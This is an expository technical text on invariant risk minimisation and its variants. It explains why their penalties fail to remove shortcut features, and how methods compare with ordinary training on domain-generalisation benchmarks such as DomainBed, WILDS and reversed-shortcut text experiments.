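### Penalties that shrink faster than the error

*On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization* (Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues) traces part of IRMv1's weakness to the Gram matrix G = E[ΦΦᵀ], which contains the average products of the features. If a classifier differs from the best one for a domain by a vector d, its risk under squared loss exceeds the minimum by dᵀGd, while the penalty, which is the squared gradient, is 4dᵀG²d. When d is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue g, the penalty is 4g times the excess risk, or only 0.4% of it if g is 0.001.

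This happens in Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear construction, where the featuriser outputs the shortcuts for a tiny share of the training examples, so the corresponding eigenvalues are tiny too. Khezeli and colleagues propose IRMv2, which penalises the excess risk dᵀGd directly. At each step, it computes the best linear classifier for each domain and the best one for the pooled data, then penalises the difference in risk between them.

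IRMv2 improves the scaling but still fails. In the construction above, changing the classifier's coefficients on the shortcuts affects predictions only on a share p of the examples, so the excess risk also goes to zero with p, although more slowly than IRMv1's penalty. Khezeli and colleagues' guarantee covers only linear featurisers and still requires more domains than shortcuts.

The new penalty can also be hard to minimise. In the regression example from earlier sections, with features X₁ and cX₂ and domains with s = 10 and s = 20, IRMv2's summed penalty is zero at c = 0 and 0.0135 for every nonzero c, because the classifier can undo any rescaling. Shrinking the shortcut feature without removing it therefore no longer lowers the penalty, but this also means that the penalty has no gradient towards c = 0. The invariant solution has a lower objective than one that uses the shortcut only when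 λ exceeds about 2,080.

Khezeli and colleagues' tests gave mixed results. On a small classification problem modelled on cows and camels, IRMv2 had error rates of 45%, 35% and 23% in three domains, compared with 47%, 52% and 47% for IRMv1. But a reference model trained with the shortcuts shuffled, which should have been close to the best possible, had error rates of 42%, 50% and 42%, so IRMv2's lead is hard to attribute to invariance. On another problem, IRMv1 had an error rate of 22% and IRMv2 about 48%. On the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, even with oracle selection, IRMv2 reached 20.9% accuracy and IRMv1 63.3%.

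### Networks that fit every training example

A large network can satisfy many invariance penalties by memorising its training data. If it gives the correct label a probability close to 1 on every example, the risk in every training domain is close to zero. The risks then have almost no variance across domains and their gradients are almost zero, whatever features the network used.

Suppose the logit favours the correct label by 10 on every training image. The cross-entropy slope then has a size of about 0.00045, and its square is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The colour classifier in the original Colored MNIST had slopes of ±0.087, whose squares are more than 30,000 times larger. IRMv1 therefore barely penalises a network that has memorised its training images, even if the network still uses colour on new ones.

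Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove a version of this for losses that are low but not zero. If the training risks sum to at most δ, the squared slope in each domain is at most 2Lδ, where L bounds how fast the slope changes with the predictor's scale. This holds because, when the slope has size g, changing the scale can lower the risk by at least g²/(2L), and the risk cannot fall below zero.

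The result holds even without memorisation. If a shortcut predicts the label almost perfectly in all training domains, a network can reach a low loss using the shortcut alone, and the IRMv1 penalty will be small too. The bound is looser for networks with large outputs because L grows with the size of the outputs.

The same argument applies to V-REx, and to gradient penalties when the gradients of individual examples vanish. It does not apply directly to feature alignment, which compares features instead of losses. The argument covers only examples that the network has fitted, so the slopes can still differ from zero on held-out images from the training domains.

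One response is to keep the network from fitting all the training data, as Sagawa and colleagues did for GroupDRO with a strong weight penalty. Yoshida and Slavakis cite work that prunes the network for the same purpose. They also cite Bayesian IRM, which seeks agreement between distributions over classifiers instead of between single fitted classifiers.

### Finite samples

With a finite sample, an exact constraint may leave no useful predictor, because even a truly invariant feature will have slightly different correlations with the label in different samples. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three domains in which shape predicts the wrong label 25% of the time in each, and colour does so 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. When they change the shape rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and the colour rates by similar amounts, the relaxed constraint accepts only the predictor that always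 outputs zero. Chance errors of half a percentage point in the shape rate are normal with about 7,500 examples per domain.

IRMv1 tolerates such errors at moderate λ, but its solution jumps to zero when λ becomes large. So λ has to grow with the sample size, but slowly enough that the penalty does not penalise chance differences. Removing a shortcut completely, however, requires a large λ.

Batch size also matters. For the colour classifier on the original Colored MNIST, the slope in domain A is 0.087, but its standard deviation across individual images is 0.69, so the typical chance error on a batch of 64 images is about as large as the slope. If colour predicted the label correctly 84% of the time in one domain and 86% in the other, reducing the chance error to the size of the slope would take more than 1,300 images per domain.

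*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares how much data IRM and ERM need. When only the distribution of inputs changes between domains, and the full input predicts the label the same way in every domain, both methods approach the same solution and neither has a clear advantage in sample size. When the label causes the shortcut, or a hidden common cause links them, ERM can remain biased no matter how much data it has, but IRM can approach the desired solution with a finite sample.

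That analysis relaxes the IRMv1 constraint by allowing a small nonzero slope in each domain. Kamath and colleagues report that it also finds IRM can have an advantage over ERM only if the domains overlap substantially in their inputs. A predictor whose calibration errors cancel still satisfies the relaxed constraint, so the result does not close the gap between IRMv1 and the original constraint. Kamath and colleagues suggest instead allowing a small excess risk over the best unrestricted classifier, but they leave open how to implement this.

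### Extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis propose a repair for training domains that are too similar. They extrapolate IRMv1's penalty in the way that MM-REx extrapolates risks. The method does not carry over directly, because the square of an average slope is not linear in the data distribution. They therefore square the slope on each example first and then average:

Jₑ = E[(d/dw ℓ(w·Φ(X), Y) at w = 1)²].

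This is never smaller than the original penalty. One version, mm-IRMv1, penalises the largest weighted average of the Jₑ, with the weights constrained as in MM-REx. The other, v-IRMv1, penalises the sum of the Jₑ plus γ times their variance.

They tested both on a regression problem with five causes and five effects, where the correct coefficients are 1 for each cause and 0 for each effect. The table gives the mean squared error of the coefficients for two training domains with different noise levels.

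| Noise levels | Causes, IRMv1 | Causes, mm-IRMv1 | Effects, IRMv1 | Effects, mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.487 | 0.218 | 0.205 | 0.131 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.798 | 0.222 | 0.464 | 0.206 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.418 | 1.006 | 0.686 | 0.564 |

Extrapolation helped most in the middle case. When the domains were closest, mm-IRMv1's error on the causes was 1.006, about what it would be if every cause were given a coefficient of zero. Extrapolation can enlarge a difference between domains, but it needs a reliable difference to start with.

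With ResNet-18, a large image network, test accuracy on Colored MNIST was 64.7% for IRMv1, 66.8% for mm-IRMv1 and 68.1% for v-IRMv1. During the last 50 passes through the data, IRMv1's training penalty was close to zero and lower than those of the two variants, yet its test accuracy was also lower. This is consistent with the concern that IRMv1 can overfit its penalty. In a smaller network, mm-IRMv1 did better than v-IRMv1. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute the reversal in ResNet-18 to the maximum in mm-IRMv1, which can switch abruptly between domains during training.

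The new penalty introduces a problem that the original did not have. If the labels are noisy, Jₑ is positive even for the best invariant predictor, because individual slopes no longer cancel. In the two-bit counterexample above, the summed Jₑ is 1.84 for shape and 0.89 for the colour-using predictor that IRMv1 accepts, so the sum favours the wrong predictor. The variance term favours shape, but v-IRMv1 ranks shape higher only if γ exceeds about 20, and this threshold is higher if λ is small.

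Exact fitting also remains a problem because the slope on every memorised example is close to zero, and so is every Jₑ. Extrapolation also doesn't help when there are too few domains. In the Gaussian example at the start of this section, the combination Z₁ + 2Z₂ has the same joint distribution with the label in both training domains. Its Jₑ are therefore equal, so reweighting the two domains cannot reveal that it is a shortcut.

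## Do the methods beat ordinary training on benchmarks of natural domains?

The failures above are mathematical possibilities and do not show how the methods perform on photographs, medical images and other data from real sources. Before 2020 this was hard to judge because each paper used its own datasets, network and way of choosing settings, so a gain over ERM could come from the method or from more careful tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both co-written the original IRM paper a year earlier, set out to compare the methods under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020).

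### How DomainBed works

Their software, DomainBed, runs every method on the same seven image datasets.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Three levels of agreement between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Six angles, from 0° to 75° | 70,000 | 10 |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
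| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product images, photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | Wildlife cameras at four locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, including clip art, quick drawings and photographs | 586,575 | 345 |

The two MNIST datasets use a small network. The other five use ResNet-50, a standard image network that has already learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A comparison then proceeds as follows:

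1. Hold out one domain as the test domain, and split every domain into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size and λ, and train a network with each on the large parts of the remaining domains.
3. Pick one of the 20 networks by a fixed selection rule, and record its accuracy on the large part of the test domain.
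4. Do this for every choice of test domain, and repeat the whole study three times with new random choices.

DomainBed has three selection rules, two of which are forms of source-only selection. The pooled rule picks the network with the highest accuracy on the small parts of the training domains. The leave-one-out rule trains each combination of settings several times, leaving out a different training domain each time, and picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the left-out domains. The third rule, oracle selection, uses the small part of the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark a method, and they allow only one accuracy measurement per network, after training ends.

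The first release compared nine methods and required 45,900 trained networks. The version published in 2021 had 14 methods, including V-REx, and required 58,000.

### Tuned ERM was hard to beat

The table gives the 2021 averages over all seven datasets, as percentages.

| Method | Pooled source-only selection | Leave-one-out selection | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
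| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| GroupDRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM's average accuracy by more than one point under any selection rule. In their results, however, CORAL is 1.8 points ahead under leave-one-out selection, but they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. They advise practitioners to use ERM or CORAL.

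Under pooled selection, IRM and V-REx have lower averages than ERM mostly because of DomainNet, where IRM scored 33.9%, V-REx 33.6% and ERM 40.9%. On the other six datasets, V-REx's average was marginally above ERM's. IRM beat ERM on VLCS (78.5% against 77.5%) and Terra Incognita (47.6% against 46.1%), and lost on PACS and OfficeHome by about two points each. Part of the DomainNet gap may come from the hyperparameter search. The program draws λ for both methods from a range between 0.1 and 100,000, and only one draw in six falls below 1, so few of the 20 trials combine a weak penalty with a good learning rate. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that running more than 20 trials did not help significantly, but they tested this on PACS.

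The choice of network affected accuracy more than the choice of method. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's lead under pooled selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that, for networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on new domains depends mainly on the network's original accuracy on ImageNet.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also used data augmentation for their ERM baseline, as they did for every method, on the five datasets not based on MNIST. They randomly cropped and flipped each image, changed its colours, and turned one image in ten grey. In the first version of the paper, they describe augmentation as a way to remove features, which can improve accuracy in other domains if those features happen to be the shortcuts. However, it added only half a point to ERM's average accuracy.

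Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison with published results shows how much the conditions matter. Representation self-challenging, which repeatedly discards the features a network relies on most, had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS but reached 85.2% under DomainBed's conditions, where ERM reached 85.5%. A better implementation of the method might recover the difference. They accept that a claim such as "no method beats ERM" can hold only for the setting where it was tested.

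### Why source-only selection favours the shortcut

Colored MNIST is the only dataset in DomainBed with a shortcut that reverses, and its results depend almost entirely on the model selection rule. The table gives accuracy on the reversed test domain, where colour matches the label 10% of the time.

| Method | Pooled source-only selection (%) | Leave-one-out selection (%) | Oracle selection (%) |
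|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 10.0 | 28.7 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 23.1 | 58.5 |
| V-REx | 10.2 | 10.1 | 55.2 |
| GroupDRO | 10.0 | 10.2 | 36.8 |
| CORAL | 9.9 | 10.2 | 31.1 |

With pooled selection, IRM scores the same as a rule that follows colour, because the selection favours networks that use colour. On held-out images from the two training domains, colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%, so a network that has discarded colour scores ten points lower than one that relies on it. The validation set has about 9,300 images, so the chance error is only about 0.4 points and will almost never reverse this ranking. If any of the 20 trials has a λ too small to have an effect, pooled selection will choose that trial, and the IRM result will effectively be an ERM result.

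Leave-one-out selection also favours networks that follow colour. A network trained where colour is right 90% of the time scores 80% on the other training domain by following colour, and one trained where colour is right 80% of the time scores 90%. A network that follows shape scores 75% in both cases. IRM's average of 23.1% is weak evidence that leave-one-out selection helps, because its standard error over three repetitions is 10.7 points.

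Leave-one-out selection fails in a different way when the reversed domain is one of the two used for training. A network trained on one of these domains learns a colour rule that is right only 10% or 20% of the time on the other, while a network that has learned nothing is right half the time. Leave-one-out selection therefore gives higher scores to settings under which training fails. This probably explains why ERM scored 50% in those two cases, compared with 72% and 73% under pooled selection.

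DomainBed's overall figure for Colored MNIST is misleading because it averages very different results. When the reversed domain is in the training data, colour predicts the label correctly for only 45% or 50% of the pooled examples, so even ERM learns shape and scores 72% and 73%, near the ceiling. When the reversed domain is held out for testing, ERM scores only 10%. The average of the three scores is 51.5%, which is close to chance.

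Oracle selection gives much higher accuracy, but it uses information that is unavailable in practice. The original IRM and V-REx results on Colored MNIST also depended on it. Even with this advantage, IRM's 58.5% in DomainBed is only 8.5 points above chance. MMD's 50.6%, with a standard error of 0.2, is about what a network would score by ignoring the image. Oracle selection would choose such a network over ones that follow colour and score 10%.

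Choosing a model by its accuracy on the training domains assumes that the test domain resembles them, while IRM assumes that it may not. Better software in DomainBed would not remove this conflict. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method without its own selection rule as incomplete. They mention several other ways to choose a model. For example, Krueger and colleagues suggest tuning the settings on the domains of a different dataset, which works only if settings transfer between datasets.

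Models can also be selected on a measure other than accuracy, such as calibration error. In experiments by Wald and colleagues on Colored MNIST, calibration error on held-out data from the training domains closely tracked accuracy on the reversed domain. Selecting on calibration error would need no test data, but calibration alone is not enough, because a constant predictor can be as well calibrated as a useful invariant one.

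### Batch size and the single test domain

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, identify two further weaknesses in how researchers had studied IRM. One is that experiments on Colored MNIST often used very large batches. Zhang and colleagues found that smaller batches improved IRM and several of its variants. Smaller batches make the gradient noisier, which can help training leave a poor solution, and the IRMv1 objective has several. However, they also make the slopes that IRMv1 penalises harder to measure.

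The other weakness is testing on only one domain. Suppose a network follows shape on 80% of images and the opposite of colour on the other 20%. In the usual test domain, where colour is right 10% of the time, it scores 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 90% = 78%, which is better than any invariant predictor, since those ignore colour. In a domain where colour is right 90% of the time, it scores 62%. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend testing on several domains with different colour correlations and reporting how much accuracy varies between them.

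*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) makes the same recommendation for benchmarks in general. It adds that even under DomainBed's protocol, information about the test domain can leak into a comparison through the range of settings researchers choose to search. It also raises concerns about pretraining and suggests starting from networks trained without labels.

### WILDS

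Results on cartoons and rotated digits are a poor guide to how a diagnostic system will perform at a new hospital. *WILDS* therefore collects ten datasets with domains such as hospitals, cameras, countries and users. Its designers worked with specialists in each application and kept only datasets where the change of domain caused a large loss of accuracy. On the tissue-slide dataset, for example, ERM's accuracy was 93.2% at hospitals in the training data and 70.3% at a new one.

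The table gives results on nine of the datasets. Higher figures are better, and all are percentages except the correlation in the poverty task. Macro F1 gives every species equal weight, however rare.

| Task and measure | ERM | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at new cameras, macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumours at a new hospital, accuracy | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
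| Cell images from new laboratory batches, accuracy | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Molecules with new structures, average precision | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Toxic comments, worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Land use in later years, worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Wealth in new countries, correlation | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Product reviews by new users, accuracy for the 10th-percentile user | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
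| Code in new repositories, accuracy | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

On the tenth task, finding wheat heads in photographs, GroupDRO scored 47.9% and ERM 51.2%. Some differences between methods are small compared with the variation between runs. On the tissue slides, for example, the scores of all four methods had standard deviations of six to eight points. But on the animal, cell and molecule tasks, IRM fell behind ERM by far too much for noise to explain.

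The comments dataset is the exception. Each of its domains is a demographic group that a comment mentions, and the worst-performing group is a small minority. GroupDRO raised accuracy on that group by 14 points by giving it more weight. CORAL and IRM also did well, but *WILDS* attributes their gains to an implementation detail that gave them more examples from the minority, so the penalties themselves may have contributed nothing.

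Selecting settings on the training domains alone cannot explain these results, because *WILDS* chose λ and the stopping point on separate validation domains, such as cameras that appeared in neither training nor testing. This favours the penalties more than DomainBed's arrangement does, since a shortcut that fails at the validation cameras lowers a network's score. *WILDS* found that, for its baseline models, this rule worked at least as well as selection on the training domains. DomainBed found that leave-one-out selection worked worse than selection on the training domains. *WILDS* suggests that the number of domains may explain the disagreement, since it has 323 cameras and Terra Incognita has four.

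According to the theory in the previous section, more domains should also help IRM to identify shortcuts, but each domain may have too little data. The molecule dataset has 437,929 molecules with 120,084 different structures, fewer than four molecules per structure on average. If each structure counts as a domain, any slope or covariance that a penalty compares will be mostly noise.

### Where things stood in 2026

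*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ERM with eight specialised methods for models that combine several kinds of input. The comparison used 7,402 trained networks and six datasets of video, sound, text and machine vibration. As in DomainBed, models were selected on pooled data from the source domains only.

| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Domain-adversarial method | Trained on the test domain |
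|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a new kitchen, from video and audio | 59.8 | 64.9 | 63.0 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon figures, from video and audio | 68.9 | 71.0 | 69.8 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults, from vibration and sound | 69.9 | 78.2 | 70.9 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment, from video, audio and text | 65.6 | 66.6 | 66.1 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which fits the sentiment task but not the 8.3-point gain on motor faults. However, the second column shows the best method for each task, chosen using the test results. The best method on kitchens came last on motor faults, below ERM, so someone choosing a method for a new task could not count on these gains.

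None of the eight methods is IRM, V-REx, GroupDRO or CORAL, so the benchmark gives only indirect evidence about them. The closest relative is the domain-adversarial method in the third column, which applies DANN's gradient reversal to each kind of input and to the combined features. It beat ERM on average in all four tasks, and in every other combination of video, audio and motion data for the two action tasks, by between 0.5 and 4.1 points. DANN did somewhat worse in DomainBed, falling half a point short of ERM under pooled selection. A September 2026 study of activity recognition is also relevant, but it combines penalties with other defences, which a later section covers.

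### New inputs or new correlations

The results may be weak because most of these benchmarks do not contain the problem that IRM addresses. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the test domain contains kinds of input that training did not, such as sketches when all the training images were photographs. In a correlation shift, the inputs are familiar but a feature's relation to the label has changed. Colored MNIST has a pure correlation shift, since every combination of shape and colour occurs in training and only the frequencies change.

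Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had similarly observed in 2020 that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably does not affect which label an image should have. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), a paper on a method for removing shortcuts, notes that the style of a domain in datasets such as VLCS does not predict the class. If dogs and houses are equally common among sketches, recognising that an image is a sketch does not help a classifier tell them apart. A penalty then has no shortcut to remove, and the difficulty is that the network is tested on a style of image it did not see in training.

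If only the inputs change between domains, IRM should in theory have no advantage over ERM, because the two approach the same solution. The DomainBed results fit this account fairly well. CORAL, which removes differences in the features between domains regardless of the label, had the best average accuracy on the datasets of photographs and drawings. On Colored MNIST with oracle selection, averaged over the three test domains, IRM reached 67.7% and V-REx 67.0%, while CORAL reached 58.6% and ERM 57.8%.

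*WILDS* fits less well, because its domains mostly bring new inputs too, yet CORAL beat ERM only on the animal photographs and the comments. If we know the kind of shift, we may be able to rule out some penalties as pointless, but the others may still fail.

### When training and test accuracy rise together

On many benchmarks, the models with the highest accuracy in the training domains also have the highest accuracy in the test domain. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that such benchmarks cannot test robustness to shortcuts, because a model that gives up a shortcut loses accuracy in the training domains and should gain it in the test domain.

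In Colored MNIST, for example, suppose that a model classifies a fraction t of images by colour and the rest by shape, and that colour gives the right label q% of the time in the test domain.

- Its training accuracy is 75 + 10t percent.
- Its test accuracy is 75 + (q − 75)t percent.

Each point of training accuracy gained by using more colour lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points when q is 10, but raises it by half a point when q is 80. In both cases colour is a shortcut whose reliability has fallen from 85%, but when q is 80 the model that uses only colour has the highest test accuracy. A benchmark with this kind of test domain would rank ERM above a perfect implementation of IRM. The ranking is correct for that domain, but it doesn't show how the methods would compare in a domain where colour reverses.

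Shape wins at any q below 75, so the shortcut only has to become less reliable than the feature one wants the model to use. Its correlation with the label does not have to reverse. Few of the common benchmarks were built to meet this condition. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a dataset for this purpose, points out that the satellite images in *WILDS* have different proportions of labels in different regions, but that the test images differ mainly in being several years newer. They do not reverse any correlation that held in training. Waterbirds and CelebA contain shortcuts but have no unseen test domain.

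The correlation between accuracies can mislead as a criterion because models differ in general quality as well as in their reliance on shortcuts. A better network recognises shape better in every domain, so both accuracies can rise together from weak to strong networks even where the shortcut does harm. To tell whether removing shortcuts improves scores on a benchmark, one would have to compare models of similar quality that rely on shortcuts to different degrees.

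*Localized Adversarial Domain* (2022) raises a simpler objection to some of DomainBed's datasets, which is that ERM is about as accurate on their unseen domains as on familiar ones. A defence has almost nothing to gain on these datasets. ERM already reaches 98.0% on Rotated MNIST, which leaves little room for any method to improve.

### The case for natural benchmarks

*WILDS* takes the opposing view that a benchmark should contain the shifts users will meet, whether or not they suit a particular method. It accepts that recoloured digits are useful for controlled study, but argues that success on them need not carry over to real deployments. It cites a method that improved accuracy on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. For a hospital that wants to know whether its tumour detector will work elsewhere, a test at another hospital is more informative than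 a test on digits, and a penalty that lowers accuracy in that test makes the detector worse for its intended use.

This is a good argument against adding an invariance penalty by default. It is weaker evidence that shortcuts are harmless, because a natural benchmark samples few of the domains that a deployed model may encounter. The tissue slides in *WILDS* come from five hospitals. If a stain or scanner happens to predict tumours in the same way at all five, the benchmark cannot measure how a model that relies on it would perform at a sixth. Some natural benchmarks are also unrealistic. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why anyone should expect a network to recognise cartoons after seeing only photographs, when collecting and labelling a few cartoons would be easier.

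*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added an artificial shortcut to real medical data and found that the specialised methods beat ERM significantly only when the shortcut was extreme. In that case, ERM relied completely on the shortcut and did worse than chance when the shortcut reversed. The other methods did better, but were still far less accurate than ERM trained on the same data without the shortcut.

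## Do the methods work when the shortcut is strong and the training domains reveal it?

Benchmarks of natural domains rarely contain a shortcut that reverses, so they are a weak test of whether IRM can remove one. Grunenwald and colleagues added such shortcuts to real text. When they reversed the shortcut in the test data, IRM was more accurate than ERM in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data that resembled the training set, where the shortcut still worked, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM.

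### Nine reversed shortcuts

The classifiers had to judge whether readers found a book review helpful, sort news articles into four topics, or tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, turned each text into 768 numbers. Grunenwald and colleagues froze this model and trained only one linear layer on top, so any difference between ERM and IRM comes from the training objective.

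Each task had one shortcut of each origin. The shortcuts that the label causes, or that share a hidden cause with it, were neutral words such as "moon" and "sun" scattered through the text. The selection-bias shortcut used a property the texts already had, such as a review's star rating or an article's length, and came from keeping more of the examples that fitted a chosen pattern. The words caused by the label agreed with it 70% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and never in the test. In the selected samples, the same proportions of examples fitted the chosen pattern.

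The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Origin of the shortcut | Task | ERM, shortcut intact | IRM, shortcut intact | ERM, shortcut reversed | IRM, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by the label | Book reviews | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| | News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| | Film plots | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Common cause | Book reviews | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
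| | News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| | Film plots | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection | Book reviews | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| | News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| | Film plots | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

In the first row, the inserted word always points to the wrong class in the test, so ERM's 11.7% accuracy means its predictions followed the word 88% of the time. IRM relied on the word much less. IRM also worked on film plots, where the genre causes the text. In theory, IRM can work in such cases as long as the class proportions stay fixed, and Grunenwald and colleagues kept the classes balanced.

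They chose λ by accuracy on the reversed data, which is oracle selection. The exact value mattered little for most tasks, and λ = 100 was best or nearly best in 31 of the 48 combinations they tried. However, the search casts doubt on the main common-cause results, because ERM beat IRM in every common-cause combination searched. For example, on news with 20% label noise, ERM scored 81.4% and IRM 77.0% at λ = 100 in the search, but 24.4% and 69.9% in the main results. The paper states that IRM won throughout and does not explain the discrepancy. The evidence is firmer for the other two origins, where IRM also led in nearly all of the search.

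### How far apart the domains must be

Grunenwald and colleagues also varied how much the shortcut's reliability differed between the training domains, while keeping the shortcut's average agreement with the label at 85% for two of the three origins. When there was no difference, IRM could not detect the shortcut and behaved like ERM. A very small difference was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and its accuracy on reversed data tended to rise as the difference grew.

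The IRMv1 penalty helps explain the gradual rise. For a classifier that uses only a shortcut with 85% average agreement, the slope in each domain is proportional to the gap in agreement between domains. The slope is 0.087 for the ten-point gap of Colored MNIST and 0.017 for a two-point gap. The penalty squares the slope, so it is 25 times smaller at two points than at ten. A fixed λ therefore penalises a shortcut much more heavily when its reliability varies a lot between domains.

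### Gender and actors' names

Inserted words like "moon" have little to do with the task, which may make them unusually easy to ignore. Grunenwald and colleagues therefore also used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with a profession. A classifier can infer gender from names and pronouns, and gender predicts profession. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and resampled the biographies so that the share of people with the usual gender for their profession was 99% in one training domain, 80% in the other and 0% in the test.

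Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from ERM's 43.35% to 78.78%. The gain was larger when the two professions had similar biographies. Accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3% for the five most similar pairs, and from 58.4% to 85.3% for five very different pairs. ERM relied more on gender when the biographies contained fewer other clues to the profession. However, on attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM reached only 47.1%, which is below chance and suggests that it still used gender.

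Gender and profession are naturally associated in these texts, but the experiment made the association far stronger. Grunenwald and colleagues also flipped 25% of the training labels, because biographies otherwise indicate a profession so clearly that gender helps little in predicting it. In a supplementary test with six professions, run only once, ERM still scored 70.6% after the association reversed.

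The third experiment used film reviews, with actors' names as a shortcut that had some meaning of its own. In 5% of reviews, a program replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman or Adam Sandler. Freeman was paired with positive reviews and Sandler with negative ones, in every altered review in one training domain and in 85% of them in the other. The test used three versions of each review: the original, one with the actor paired with its sentiment in training, and one with the other actor.

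| Accuracy (%) | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged reviews | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Expected actor | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Misleading actor | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| All three together | 73.9 | 70.4 |

IRM with λ = 100 reduced the average harm done by the misleading name from 18.6 points to 4.9, but it also lowered pooled accuracy by 3.5 points. Pooled accuracy is a poor measure of robustness here because it includes reviews on which following the actor's name helps. At λ = 10, pooled accuracy rose slightly, to 74.5%, but the average harm was still 14.6 points.

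The 4.9-point average makes the strong penalty look better than it was, because it combines two effects that partly cancel. A misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points and raised it on positive reviews by 5.1. The network had begun to treat Sandler's name as a sign of a positive review. The average effect, ignoring signs, was 10.0 points at λ = 100 and 6.3 at λ = 75, so the weaker penalty left the classifier less sensitive to the names. The best λ also depended on how common the shortcut was. When 25% of reviews contained one of the names, λ = 50 cut the average harm from 29.1 points to 11.5 and raised pooled accuracy by about a point.

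All these results come from domains designed to expose the shortcut. The frozen encoder also matters. In the two-class tasks, the linear layer has 768 weights for tens of thousands of training texts, too few to memorise them all and make the penalty vanish, as a large network can. Grunenwald and colleagues therefore leave fully trained language models to future work. They also compared IRM only with ERM, so we do not know whether GroupDRO or Just Train Twice would have done better.

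### Why label noise makes the shortcut more tempting

In the search for λ, IRM's advantage over ERM also depended on label noise. On the news task with a shortcut caused by the label, ERM reached 80.7% on reversed data without added noise in the training labels, compared with 73.3% for IRM with λ = 100. With 25% of the labels flipped, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM scored 80.5%. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) gives an explanation that applies even when the invariant feature is the better predictor.

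Their theorem concerns a linear classifier with more inputs than training examples. Besides invariant and shortcut features, the data contain thousands of irrelevant inputs, which allow the classifier to memorise any example it would otherwise misclassify. Among the classifiers that fit all the training labels, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest weights. Memorising an example makes the weights larger, so how much the classifier relies on each feature depends partly on how many examples it would still have to memorise when using that feature.

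Let n be the number of examples, γ the share in which the shortcut matches the true label, and η the share of flipped labels. A classifier using the invariant feature, which predicts the true label perfectly, has to memorise the nη flipped examples. A classifier using the shortcut has to memorise more, and the difference is

n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η).

With 1,000 examples, γ = 99% and clean labels, the invariant classifier has no examples to memorise, while the shortcut classifier has ten. With 25% label noise, the invariant classifier has to memorise 250 examples and the shortcut classifier 255, so the invariant feature's advantage falls from ten examples to five. If the invariant feature needs larger weights than the shortcut, as complex features often do, saving five examples may not make up for the difference, and the shortcut classifier would then be smaller overall.

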